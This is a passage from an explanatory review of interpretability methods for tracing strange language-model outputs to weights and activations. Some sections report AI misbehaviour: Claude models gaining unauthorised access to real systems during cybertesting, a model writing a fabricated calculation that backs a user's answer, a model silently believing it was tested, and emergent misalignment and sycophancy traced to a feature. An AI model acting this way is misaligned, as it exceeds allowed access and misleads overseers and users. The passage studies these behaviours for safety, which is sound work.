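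In another example, the model predicted a closing angle bracket after a short list of variables with a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP part lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then gave more probability to other closing symbols, so these two parts seem to specify the type of bracket rather than the need to close one. Removing a different part, in the last attention layer, also destroyed the prediction. The researchers think this part mainly sets the typical size of the activations, so, as with a super weight, the large effect of removing it reveals little about how the model handles brackets.

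Even the long explanations only record how strongly one part influences another on a particular sentence. They don't give the function that connects the two parts, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and call their account of the network's behaviour incomplete.

### Testing the parts by editing them

Predicting what an edit will do is a good test of whether a researcher understands the part being edited. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of a language model that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

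The edit worked, but it had more side effects than LoRA, a standard way of training a small adjustment to the weights, when LoRA was given 947 examples. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. The edit is useful evidence that this part does what they thought, but it doesn't show that decomposition is the best way to repair a model.

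Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran a stricter test in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their version splits only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs into small parts and leaves the rest in one large remainder. During training, the remainder may be removed when the model processes the chosen inputs, but it stays in place for all other text. The small parts must therefore account for the model's behaviour on the chosen inputs without interfering with its behaviour on other text.

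They applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting the matrices that handle tokens. The two prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 parts. Some mattered for only one prompt, and removing them erased that prompt's completion with almost no effect on other text. When the researchers ran an ordinary decomposition on the two prompts alone, removing its parts heavily damaged the model's output on unrelated text.

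Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions of a part specific to "np" and a part specific to "pd", after adjusting their sizes. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer pieces of code. Most other predictions barely changed. The decomposition had not been trained to allow swaps, so this is stronger evidence than an ablation that the parts contain these associations. They tried the swap on only two pairs of parts, picked beforehand as promising, and they note that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit.

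The targeted method also needs less computation. For CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, it used about 7% as much as the full decomposition of the four-layer model. A model made of only the resulting 1,638 parts still predicted CSS fairly well, but it failed on English and other programming languages.

The number of parts depends heavily on the chosen inputs. In the four-layer model, the targeted decomposition found 77 parts for the two import prompts, while the full decomposition used 1,708 for the same prompts. One reason is that the method can merge parts that are always active together on the chosen inputs. This is fine for editing, but it means that a short list of parts isn't evidence that the network's computation is simple.

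A more worrying problem arises when two mechanisms can each produce the same output, because the pressure to use few parts will favour keeping one and ignoring the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that had learned the same copying task in two separate layers, and the decomposition missed many of the relevant parts. They also found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed duplicates, but no such signs in the decomposition for the import prompts. Someone who traced a strange output to one mechanism and removed that mechanism might find that the network still produced the output.

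### A rival decomposition

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that VPD does badly on larger models because it evaluates the parts by the network's final output, many layers later. Their method, ASPD, checks whether the parts reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to. It also ties each part to a feature of the activations, so that the part is active only when the feature is. This narrows the choice among the many possible splits.

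They compared the two methods on one weight matrix from each of three language models. First they chose a feature in the output of the matrix, using features from a separately trained sparse autoencoder so as not to favour their own. They then removed the parts that affected that feature most and divided the change in the chosen feature by the change in the others. Finally, they compared this with removing the same number of random parts. A value of 1 means the selection was no better than random:

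| Model | ASPD, one feature | VPD, one feature | ASPD, several features | VPD, several features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.8 |

ASPD did better than VPD in every comparison, although on Gemma an adapted version of an older method, the transcoder, did better than both, with 4.3 and 4.0. VPD's parts were also harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For parts of Qwen, it was right 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% for random guessing.

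ASPD's advantage in editing is smaller before the scores are compared with those for random parts. For a single feature in Qwen, the raw score was 0.053 for ASPD and 0.020 for VPD, a ratio of about 2.6. The comparison raises that ratio to seven, and much of the increase comes from the baseline, because removing random ASPD parts was apparently less precise than removing random VPD parts.

The matter is unsettled for other reasons too. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, and a method this complicated may need careful tuning for each model. They also decomposed one matrix at a time in this comparison, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed almost a whole network together. Finally, the test measures how precisely an edit changes features in the activations, which is what ASPD is designed to improve.

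The deeper disagreement is about what a decomposition has to guarantee. ASPD drops two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements to their approach and found that they often made the results worse. Bushnaq and colleagues would reply that without them, the parts may reproduce the network's behaviour by a different route from the one the network uses. ASPD's better edits are a good reason to prefer it for editing a model. Dropping the second requirement is a serious loss when the goal is to learn how a strange output arose, though the poor results on larger models suggest that VPD may not yet achieve this either.

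Cao and colleagues also tested ASPD on a behaviour whose mechanism was already largely known. When a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, GPT-2 tends to predict the other name next, and earlier research had identified attention heads that do this. Cao and colleagues trained ASPD on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and found parts that matched the known steps, such as detecting the repeated name. Removing one pair of parts from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern described in the earlier research. Some parts were broader than expected. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, whereas the researchers had looked for a response to a particular name.

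### Describing single weights

If a network had few enough connections, researchers might be able to interpret its weights directly, without splitting them into parts. Some have trained sparse transformers, in which about 98% or 99% of the weights are exactly zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the remaining weights have simple descriptions.

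They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to another language model. It wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short pieces of Python code, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss with the weight at zero − original loss)

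They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply. A good rule has a high recovery in the first test and a low one in the second. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.02, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.09, the reverse recovery is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.8, which passes their threshold of 0.75. They rejected rules that applied to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that is always true would have full recovery without explaining anything.

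The share of nonzero weights that passed depended on how strictly they tested the rules:

| Model | Same text used to write the rule | One new sample of text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

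The paper's abstract states that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but this doesn't match the paper's results. By the strictest test, the figures are 15.0% and 9.6%. Sparse and ordinary models clearly differ either way, but the absolute percentages are less certain because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points when the researchers used a different language model to write the rules.

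Looking at single weights can reveal distinctions that aren't visible in a unit's activation. One unit in the Python model seems to detect numbers. Of its nine nonzero incoming weights, some respond to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit ones. In the stories model, a unit is active on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on similar words such as "thought" and "believed". If this unit failed to respond to a verb of speech, a researcher could use these descriptions to choose which weights to examine first.

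The descriptions only cover when a weight matters, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. Knowing that a weight matters on the word "import" doesn't tell us what the network does with its signal. The rules also refer only to nearby tokens, so they can't express "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, but a rule that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may have equally simple roles that this kind of rule can't describe.

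### Strange outputs that nobody planted

None of these studies starts with an unexplained error by a language model and works back to the weights that caused it. Researchers have used weight patching to locate the ability to follow instructions, and they have used the decompositions mostly to explain correct predictions, such as "her" after "The princess lost". The closest cases to a bizarre output are the surprised emoticons and the swapped "np" and "pd", both of which the researchers created themselves. Research on image classifiers is further ahead, because researchers there have at least changed weights in response to real misclassifications.

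Model size is one obstacle. The complete decompositions cover models with at most a few hundred million weights, and the tests on Qwen-3-8B covered a single matrix. Many puzzling errors in current language models involve long answers or several steps of reasoning, which the fully decomposed models are too small to produce.

The targeted decomposition looks like the most practical starting point, since it can begin with a single prompt and doesn't need a second model without the fault. An investigator could start with the prompt that produced the strange output and see which parts the network needed for it. One prompt probably wouldn't be enough, though, because the method can merge parts that are always active together. Decomposing the "numpy" and "pandas" import prompts together separated the parts specific to each from those they shared. The investigator could similarly add a very similar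 prompt that gets a normal answer, then remove or swap the parts that only the original prompt uses.

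## Changing activations to explain strange outputs

Researchers who investigate unplanned errors in language models have mostly changed activations rather than weights. An activation change lasts for a single run and can be limited to one token or image patch, so an investigator can start from the strange output and doesn't need a second model. The hard part is choosing which activations to change, because a large model has so many.

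### Flaws in generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image. Early GANs often produced smears and distorted patches that nobody had deliberately introduced. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for the units that caused these flaws. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019), a shorter account of this work, describes the procedure. A person looked at the ten images for which each unit was most active and marked the unit as suspicious if many of them had visible flaws. The researchers identified 20 units this way and ablated them.

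The flaws shrank or disappeared. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, fell from 52.87 to 32.11. Ablating 20 random units left it almost unchanged, at 52.27. People preferred the altered images to the originals 79.0% of the time when the suspicious units were ablated, and 50.8% of the time when the random ones were.

This is convincing evidence that the 20 units help produce the flaws, partly because the repair works across many images. It doesn't explain why the units become active on some images, or what function they learned in training. They may have a useful role elsewhere that doesn't show up in the average score.

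In another experiment in the same work, the researchers found units that cause doors to appear and switched them on at different places in a scene. A door appeared in some places but not in others. The later layers must therefore combine the "door" signal with information about the surroundings, so the units' label alone isn't enough to predict the picture.

### Why 9.11 looked larger than 9.8

In 2024, several language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, investigated the error in Llama 3.1 8B with a tool called Monitor. Monitor gives each MLP unit an automatically written description, estimates how much each unit contributed to the answer and groups those that contributed most by topic. Two of the groups, one about the September 11 attacks and the other about Bible verses, had no obvious connection to the question. When the researchers switched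 those units off, the model answered correctly.

The descriptions suggest that the model may have been ordering the numbers as dates or verses, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. A heatmap over the question could only have highlighted "9.11" and "9.8", which anyone would have expected.

The corrected answer is still weak evidence for the hypothesis, because there were only two plausible answers and many disturbances might switch the model from one to the other. The hypothesis also predicts that switching off the verse units will help with 7.9 and 7.12, where verse order and decimal order disagree, but make little difference to 9.8 and 9.4, where they agree. Even if both predictions hold, dates and verses may not be the only source of the mistake, because software versions also run from 9.8 to 9.11. It is also unclear how later layers turn a signal about verses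 into the judgement "larger".

### Feature dictionaries

Monitor describes one unit at a time, but many units seem to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one unit in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Under this explanation, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of values across many units.

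Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, with a strength of 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74). The first unit would also be at −1 if only the third concept were present at the same strength, so its value doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone who knew the three directions could recover the right concept from both values.

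A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that SALVE used to find its "tower" feature, tries to learn such a list of directions, often called a dictionary. It has two steps. The first calculates the strength fᵢ of every feature from the activations a:

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

The second adds up the features' directions dᵢ to rebuild the activations:

â = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here E, b, c and the directions are all learned. Training minimises

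‖a − â‖² + λΣᵢ fᵢ

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, whose weight is λ, penalises using many features at once. Other versions enforce sparsity differently, but the compromise is the same.

A transcoder is closely related to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input rather than reconstructing its own input. Researchers can therefore replace the block with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer contribute to features in the next.

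Neither kind of dictionary rebuilds activations exactly. If the real activations in the example were (−0.9, 1.8), the dictionary might still rebuild (−1, 1.74), leaving an error of (0.1, 0.06). Researchers can add the error back so that the model behaves normally, but part of the computation then depends on numbers that no feature describes.

The error can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when the best SAEs of the time replace the activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computation. Replacing several layers at once could do further damage. In a reply, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that converting loss into computation is difficult, and guessed that SAEs can be useful anyway.

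Others doubt that a dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed units in the older image classifier where researchers first studied them. On this account, faults in the classifier's design made its later layers incoherent, and 99% to 100% of last-layer units in newer designs are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with trillions of weights.

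*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a result that supports this view. In a language model where only some blocks of units handle each token, removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. However, Bushnaq points out that percentages of loss are misleading. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed, a rise of about 8% in the loss was equivalent to undoing 88% of the training. If units are as legible as the 2.9% result suggests, investigators could study them directly, as Transluce did, and avoid the dictionary's error.

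### False answers about names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They diagrammed which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked the diagram by raising or suppressing some of those features in the original model.

One of their questions was why the model sometimes makes up facts about people. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. The diagrams suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model acts as an assistant. Features for familiar names suppress that group, so the model can answer.

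The researchers tested this by switching on the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then produced the answer that Batkin plays chess. Switching on these features can therefore replace a refusal with a false answer, and the false answer shows that the model had not stored the correct one.

Something similar seems to happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to activate the "known answer" features, although the model apparently couldn't recall a paper he did write. This explains the error much better than "the model hallucinated", because it identifies a decision that went wrong and suggests where to look in similar cases. An input heatmap would probably highlight Karpathy's name whether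 the answer was true or false.

The explanation doesn't cover why the model represents familiarity with a person separately from knowledge of that person's papers. The diagrams also take the attention pattern as given, so they show what information the attention heads moved but not why they moved it from one token rather than another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are a favourable selection.

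### A false account of how the model added

When asked how it reached an answer, a language model can give a wrong explanation. The same study tested this with 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 and explained that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. But the model's features indicated that it had used a different method.

The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the total at near 92. The other computed the last digit exactly, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Combining a total near 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95. Changing these features altered the output in ways that fit this account. Nothing in the diagram corresponded to carrying a 1.

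The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds. Nothing in that process would give the model access to its own features when someone asks for a description, so its false explanation needn't be an attempt to deceive.

In a more troubling example from the study, the researchers gave the model a cosine calculation that it couldn't do internally, along with an answer that the user claimed to have found. The model wrote out what looked like an independent calculation. Internally, it had worked backwards from the user's answer to choose an intermediate number that would lead to it. A reader would have taken the written steps as confirmation of the user's answer.

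So a model's written explanation is an output that needs checking too. It may be accurate in many cases, but the addition example shows that a model can give a correct answer along with a clear, conventional explanation that is false.

### Tracing misaligned replies to a feature

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) studied stranger behaviour in models at OpenAI. After further training on inaccurate health information, one model gave harmful or hostile replies on other subjects too, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. A second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

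Earlier work at OpenAI had compared a model's features before and after the harmful training and had found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. That approach needs both versions of the model. It can also miss the cause, because the features that change most during training needn't be the ones that produce a particular reply. The new method works with the misbehaving model alone:

1. Run the model several times on the same prompt, and keep a pair of replies, one that shows the unwanted behaviour and one that doesn't.
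2. For each feature, estimate how much less likely each reply would become if the feature returned to its average level.
3. Subtract the estimate for the good reply from the estimate for the bad one.
4. Average the difference over many prompts, and select the features with the highest results.

The second step uses the same kind of gradient estimate as attribution patching. At a given token, let a be the model's activations, ā their average over many prompts, d the direction of a feature, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The loss here is low when the reply is likely. The feature's score is

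δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Suppose feature P has a gradient of −0.5 but is at its average level, so its score is 0. Feature Q has a gradient of only −0.2 but is 4 units above average, so its score is 0.8. If the estimate is accurate, returning Q to its average would cut the reply's probability by a little over half. Increasing P would make the reply more likely, but P didn't contribute to it this time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw this distinction too, arguing that gradients alone identify features that could cause a reply, while their score is meant to identify features that did.

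The formula can also identify a feature that mattered because it was unusually weak. A feature with a gradient of 0.3 that is 2 units below average scores 0.6, because a normal amount of it would have made the bad reply less likely. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features related to a helpful assistant weakened after the harmful training, and that they have a causal link to good behaviour.

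For the first model, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of replies to select 100 features from a dictionary that typically has about two million. They tested each feature by steering, which means adding some of the feature's direction to the activations or removing some of it. They tried to make the misaligned model behave better and a well-behaved model behave worse, and GPT-5 graded the replies. Of 100 features chosen instead by comparing two models, fewer had a clear effect in both tests, and the average effect was smaller. The same was true for the model that endorsed users' beliefs, for which they used 148 pairs.

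The same feature came first in both cases, which surprised the researchers. They named it "provocative" because the words most closely associated with it include "outrage" and "screaming" and it is most active on heated political writing. Adding it to the well-behaved models increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

Those two numbers are impressive, but they come from adding the feature to a model that was behaving well. Adding a feature for extreme rhetoric might make almost any model's replies worse, whatever first caused the problem. Suppressing the feature in the misbehaving model is a more relevant test of whether it caused the original replies. The researchers did this too, and suppressing many of the 100 features reduced the bad behaviour.

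How the training data leads to the feature is also largely unexplained. Nobody knows why inaccurate health advice should make a model more provocative, or why flattering a user should involve the same feature as hostility. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this convergence surprising and say it needs more attention.

### LRP as a way to find the right activations

Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between a feature's actual and average levels. They mention LRP as one remedy. LRP heatmaps have problems, but here LRP scores hidden units instead of pixels, and researchers can check those scores by intervening.

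In the toy network for horses, ablating h₂ lowers the horse logit by exactly 6, which is h₂'s relevance. A hidden unit's relevance can therefore correctly predict the effect of an intervention, even when the pixel scores are hard to interpret.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these hidden scores. It runs LRP backwards through one hidden unit at a time and draws a heatmap for each. In the toy network, the map for h₂ gives all 6 points to the watermark, while the map for h₁ gives 2 to the horse shape and −1 to the watermark. The ordinary heatmap adds these together, giving 2 to the horse shape and 5 to the watermark. A unit's map, along with example images in which the unit was highly relevant, gives a person some idea of what the unit detects and where.

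Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, went further and used LRP to estimate activation patching. RelP, short for relevance patching, works like attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ that comes from LRP:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · ρ

A unit's relevance is its activation times ρ. The method takes as little compute as attribution patching.

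The two estimates differ where the network is nonlinear. Many language models use a smooth function called GELU in place of ReLU. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution is below x. The gradient measures the slope of this curve at x. The LRP rule treats Φ(x) as a constant, so its coefficient is the slope of a straight line from zero to the point on the curve. For three changes to the input of a single GELU, the results are:

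| Change in x | True change in output | Gradient estimate | LRP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 to 0 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| −0.75 to 1 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.84 |

In the first two rows, the curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient fails to detect the effect. LRP is exactly right when the new value is 0 and at least detects the effect when the new value is 1. But the gradient is more accurate than LRP in the last row.

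Transformers repeatedly rescale the activations at each token to a standard size. This is another nonlinearity that causes trouble for gradients, because the amount of rescaling depends on the activations themselves. RelP treats both that amount and the attention weights as fixed. For products of activations, it uses the same equal split as AttnLRP, so its scores may also depend on the order of multiplication.

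Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the kind of two-name sentence that Cao and colleagues studied, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". They made 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swapped roles, ran real activation patching on eight language models, and compared the results with the estimates from attribution patching and RelP. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP was also clearly better for the residual stream, but the improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

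That is a large gain for almost no extra computation, but the estimated effects could still be the wrong size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The estimates are good enough for choosing which components to patch, but an investigator should then patch those components to measure their actual effects.

A second experiment combined RelP with an SAE to find the features that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. The researchers kept a chosen set of features, replaced everything else with averages and calculated

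faithfulness = (result with the chosen set − result with everything averaged) / (full model's result − result with everything averaged)

If the full model scores 3 on the task, the averaged model scores −1 and the chosen set scores 2, the set's faithfulness is 3/4. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 ordinary units accounted for only half of it. RelP's choices were about as good as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps to calculate each score.

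When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that the SAE couldn't reconstruct, performance collapsed. Removing the same kind of error from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. So the short list of readable features worked only in combination with the SAE's reconstruction error, which nobody can read.

### What this rescues

RelP is the best evidence that LRP can give information about what happens inside a network. Its rules use the weights and activations of every layer above the chosen component, and its estimates agree closely with the effects of real interventions in several models. The proof that LRP heatmaps lose the influence of the upper layers concerns the positive-only rule, so it doesn't apply when RelP uses the basic rule in linear layers.

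The success doesn't carry over to heatmaps of the input, though. Networks A and B, which received the same heatmap at (1, 1), show why. Copying h₃'s activation from a run on the watermark alone lowers network B's output by 1, and RelP estimates this effect exactly, as attribution patching would. Both methods get it right because they use the second photograph, which a heatmap of the first one doesn't.

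Someone who has only the strange output must find a suitable comparison. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this among their limitations. They used ready-made pairs of prompts with single-token answers, and leave longer texts and cases without a known comparison to future work. Sampling replies, as OpenAI did, avoids part of this problem because the model generates both the bad reply and the good one, but this only works if the model sometimes gives a good reply to the same prompt.

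RelP also identifies which component mattered but not what it computed. In the 9.11 example, a good estimate could have identified the Bible-verse units directly, but an investigator would still have had to discover what they respond to and work out why that matters for decimals.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use LRP in an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that uses averaged gradients to turn a hidden layer's activations into words. These words show which concepts the model represents partway through a task. The new version, the J++ lens, applies LRP in its backward passes and discards groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present this as an early result, to be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

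### Translating activations into text

In 2026, the strange outputs that most needed explaining were often actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

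Highlighting the words "no internet access" in the prompt wouldn't show whether the models in the four cases still believed they were in a simulation when they broke in. A model's own account might be no more accurate than its account of how it adds numbers.

Researchers can try to answer such questions with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Omitting important information should make the reconstruction worse, so training rewards more informative descriptions.

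The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They then checked their findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to these descriptions did better than the alternatives, and could succeed even without seeing the data that caused the problem.

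This is a big improvement on a list of two million features, each of which needs a name. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. The two copies could end up using wording that helps one rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. The descriptions do become more informative during training, which is reassuring, but the independent checks matter more. An investigator could also use a description to intervene, by changing "this is a test" to "this is real", converting both versions back into activations, and adding the difference to the model's activations. If the behaviour didn't change, the belief probably wasn't the cause.

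The Jacobian lens has similar limits. It can only express concepts that fit into a single token, and its developers concede that it may miss misbehaviour a model has practised so often that the misbehaviour no longer passes through the part of the network the lens reads. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that other researchers have replicated the core claims about the lens on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

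### The state of the tools in December 2026

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team for years mainly aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they interact, as the study of names and addition had done. A complete account of this kind has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

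Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. So investigators increasingly need to look at activations to learn what a model was "thinking" when it did something unexpected, and the team has put considerable effort into investigations like those of the cybersecurity incidents.

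Lindsey thinks translating activations into text is the approach that is now working. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if it only flags suspicious cases for people to examine. Explaining a particular strange output is harder, because the description has to be right in that case and the investigator has to show that what it describes affected the output.

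## How interventions can mislead

When changing a component changes the output, researchers usually infer what the component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that inference on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They then removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

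Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The chip's transistors make up simple devices such as adders, which any program can use, but someone who didn't know the design might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". For example, a transistor that handles the carry in an addition would look specific to Donkey Kong if the other two games never needed to carry while starting up.

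Jonas and Kording partly concede that removing transistors was a poor choice of experiment, saying it would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. A researcher could also run the chip on 2 + 4 and 2 + 5, copy the voltage on one wire from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes from 6 to 7. This technique, called activation patching, would identify a wire that carries the last binary digit of the second number.

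So better interventions would teach us more about the chip. But someone investigating a strange output usually starts with a whole behaviour, as in the games experiment, and doesn't yet know which operation to isolate. Jonas and Kording also consider locating a function only a very early step towards understanding it.

### Removing a component can understate its importance

In language models, ablating an important component may hardly change the answer. *The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reports this for a model with seven billion weights, tested on 1,209 factual prompts. It measures each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit, including through any resulting changes in later layers.

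Ablating a layer can understate its contribution to an answer because later layers may compensate. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer had directly added, even though any disruption to later layers should have made the drop larger. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers that normally push down the leading answer's logit also pushed it down less once that logit had fallen. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit on average, so a layer that added 10 to the logit would appear to add only 3.

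Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text too, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the step that rescales the activations before the output. If S is the size of the activations before the ablation and S′ the size afterwards, then

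change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The drop is smaller because the remaining activations are scaled up by 2%, not because another component compensates for the missing head.

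In other cases particular components do become more important. GPT-2 small has three attention heads that help it choose the right name in the two-name sentences about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as ablating each group separately and adding the effects.

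Their remedy is to measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed, and to rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most closely matched the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing those sets instead gave an average AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the three main heads in particular and not just to any disturbance.

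The method requires knowing the main heads at the start, which is difficult when self-repair has hidden them. An investigator could begin with components that have a large direct effect, even if ablating them seems to do little.

### Backups that were active all along

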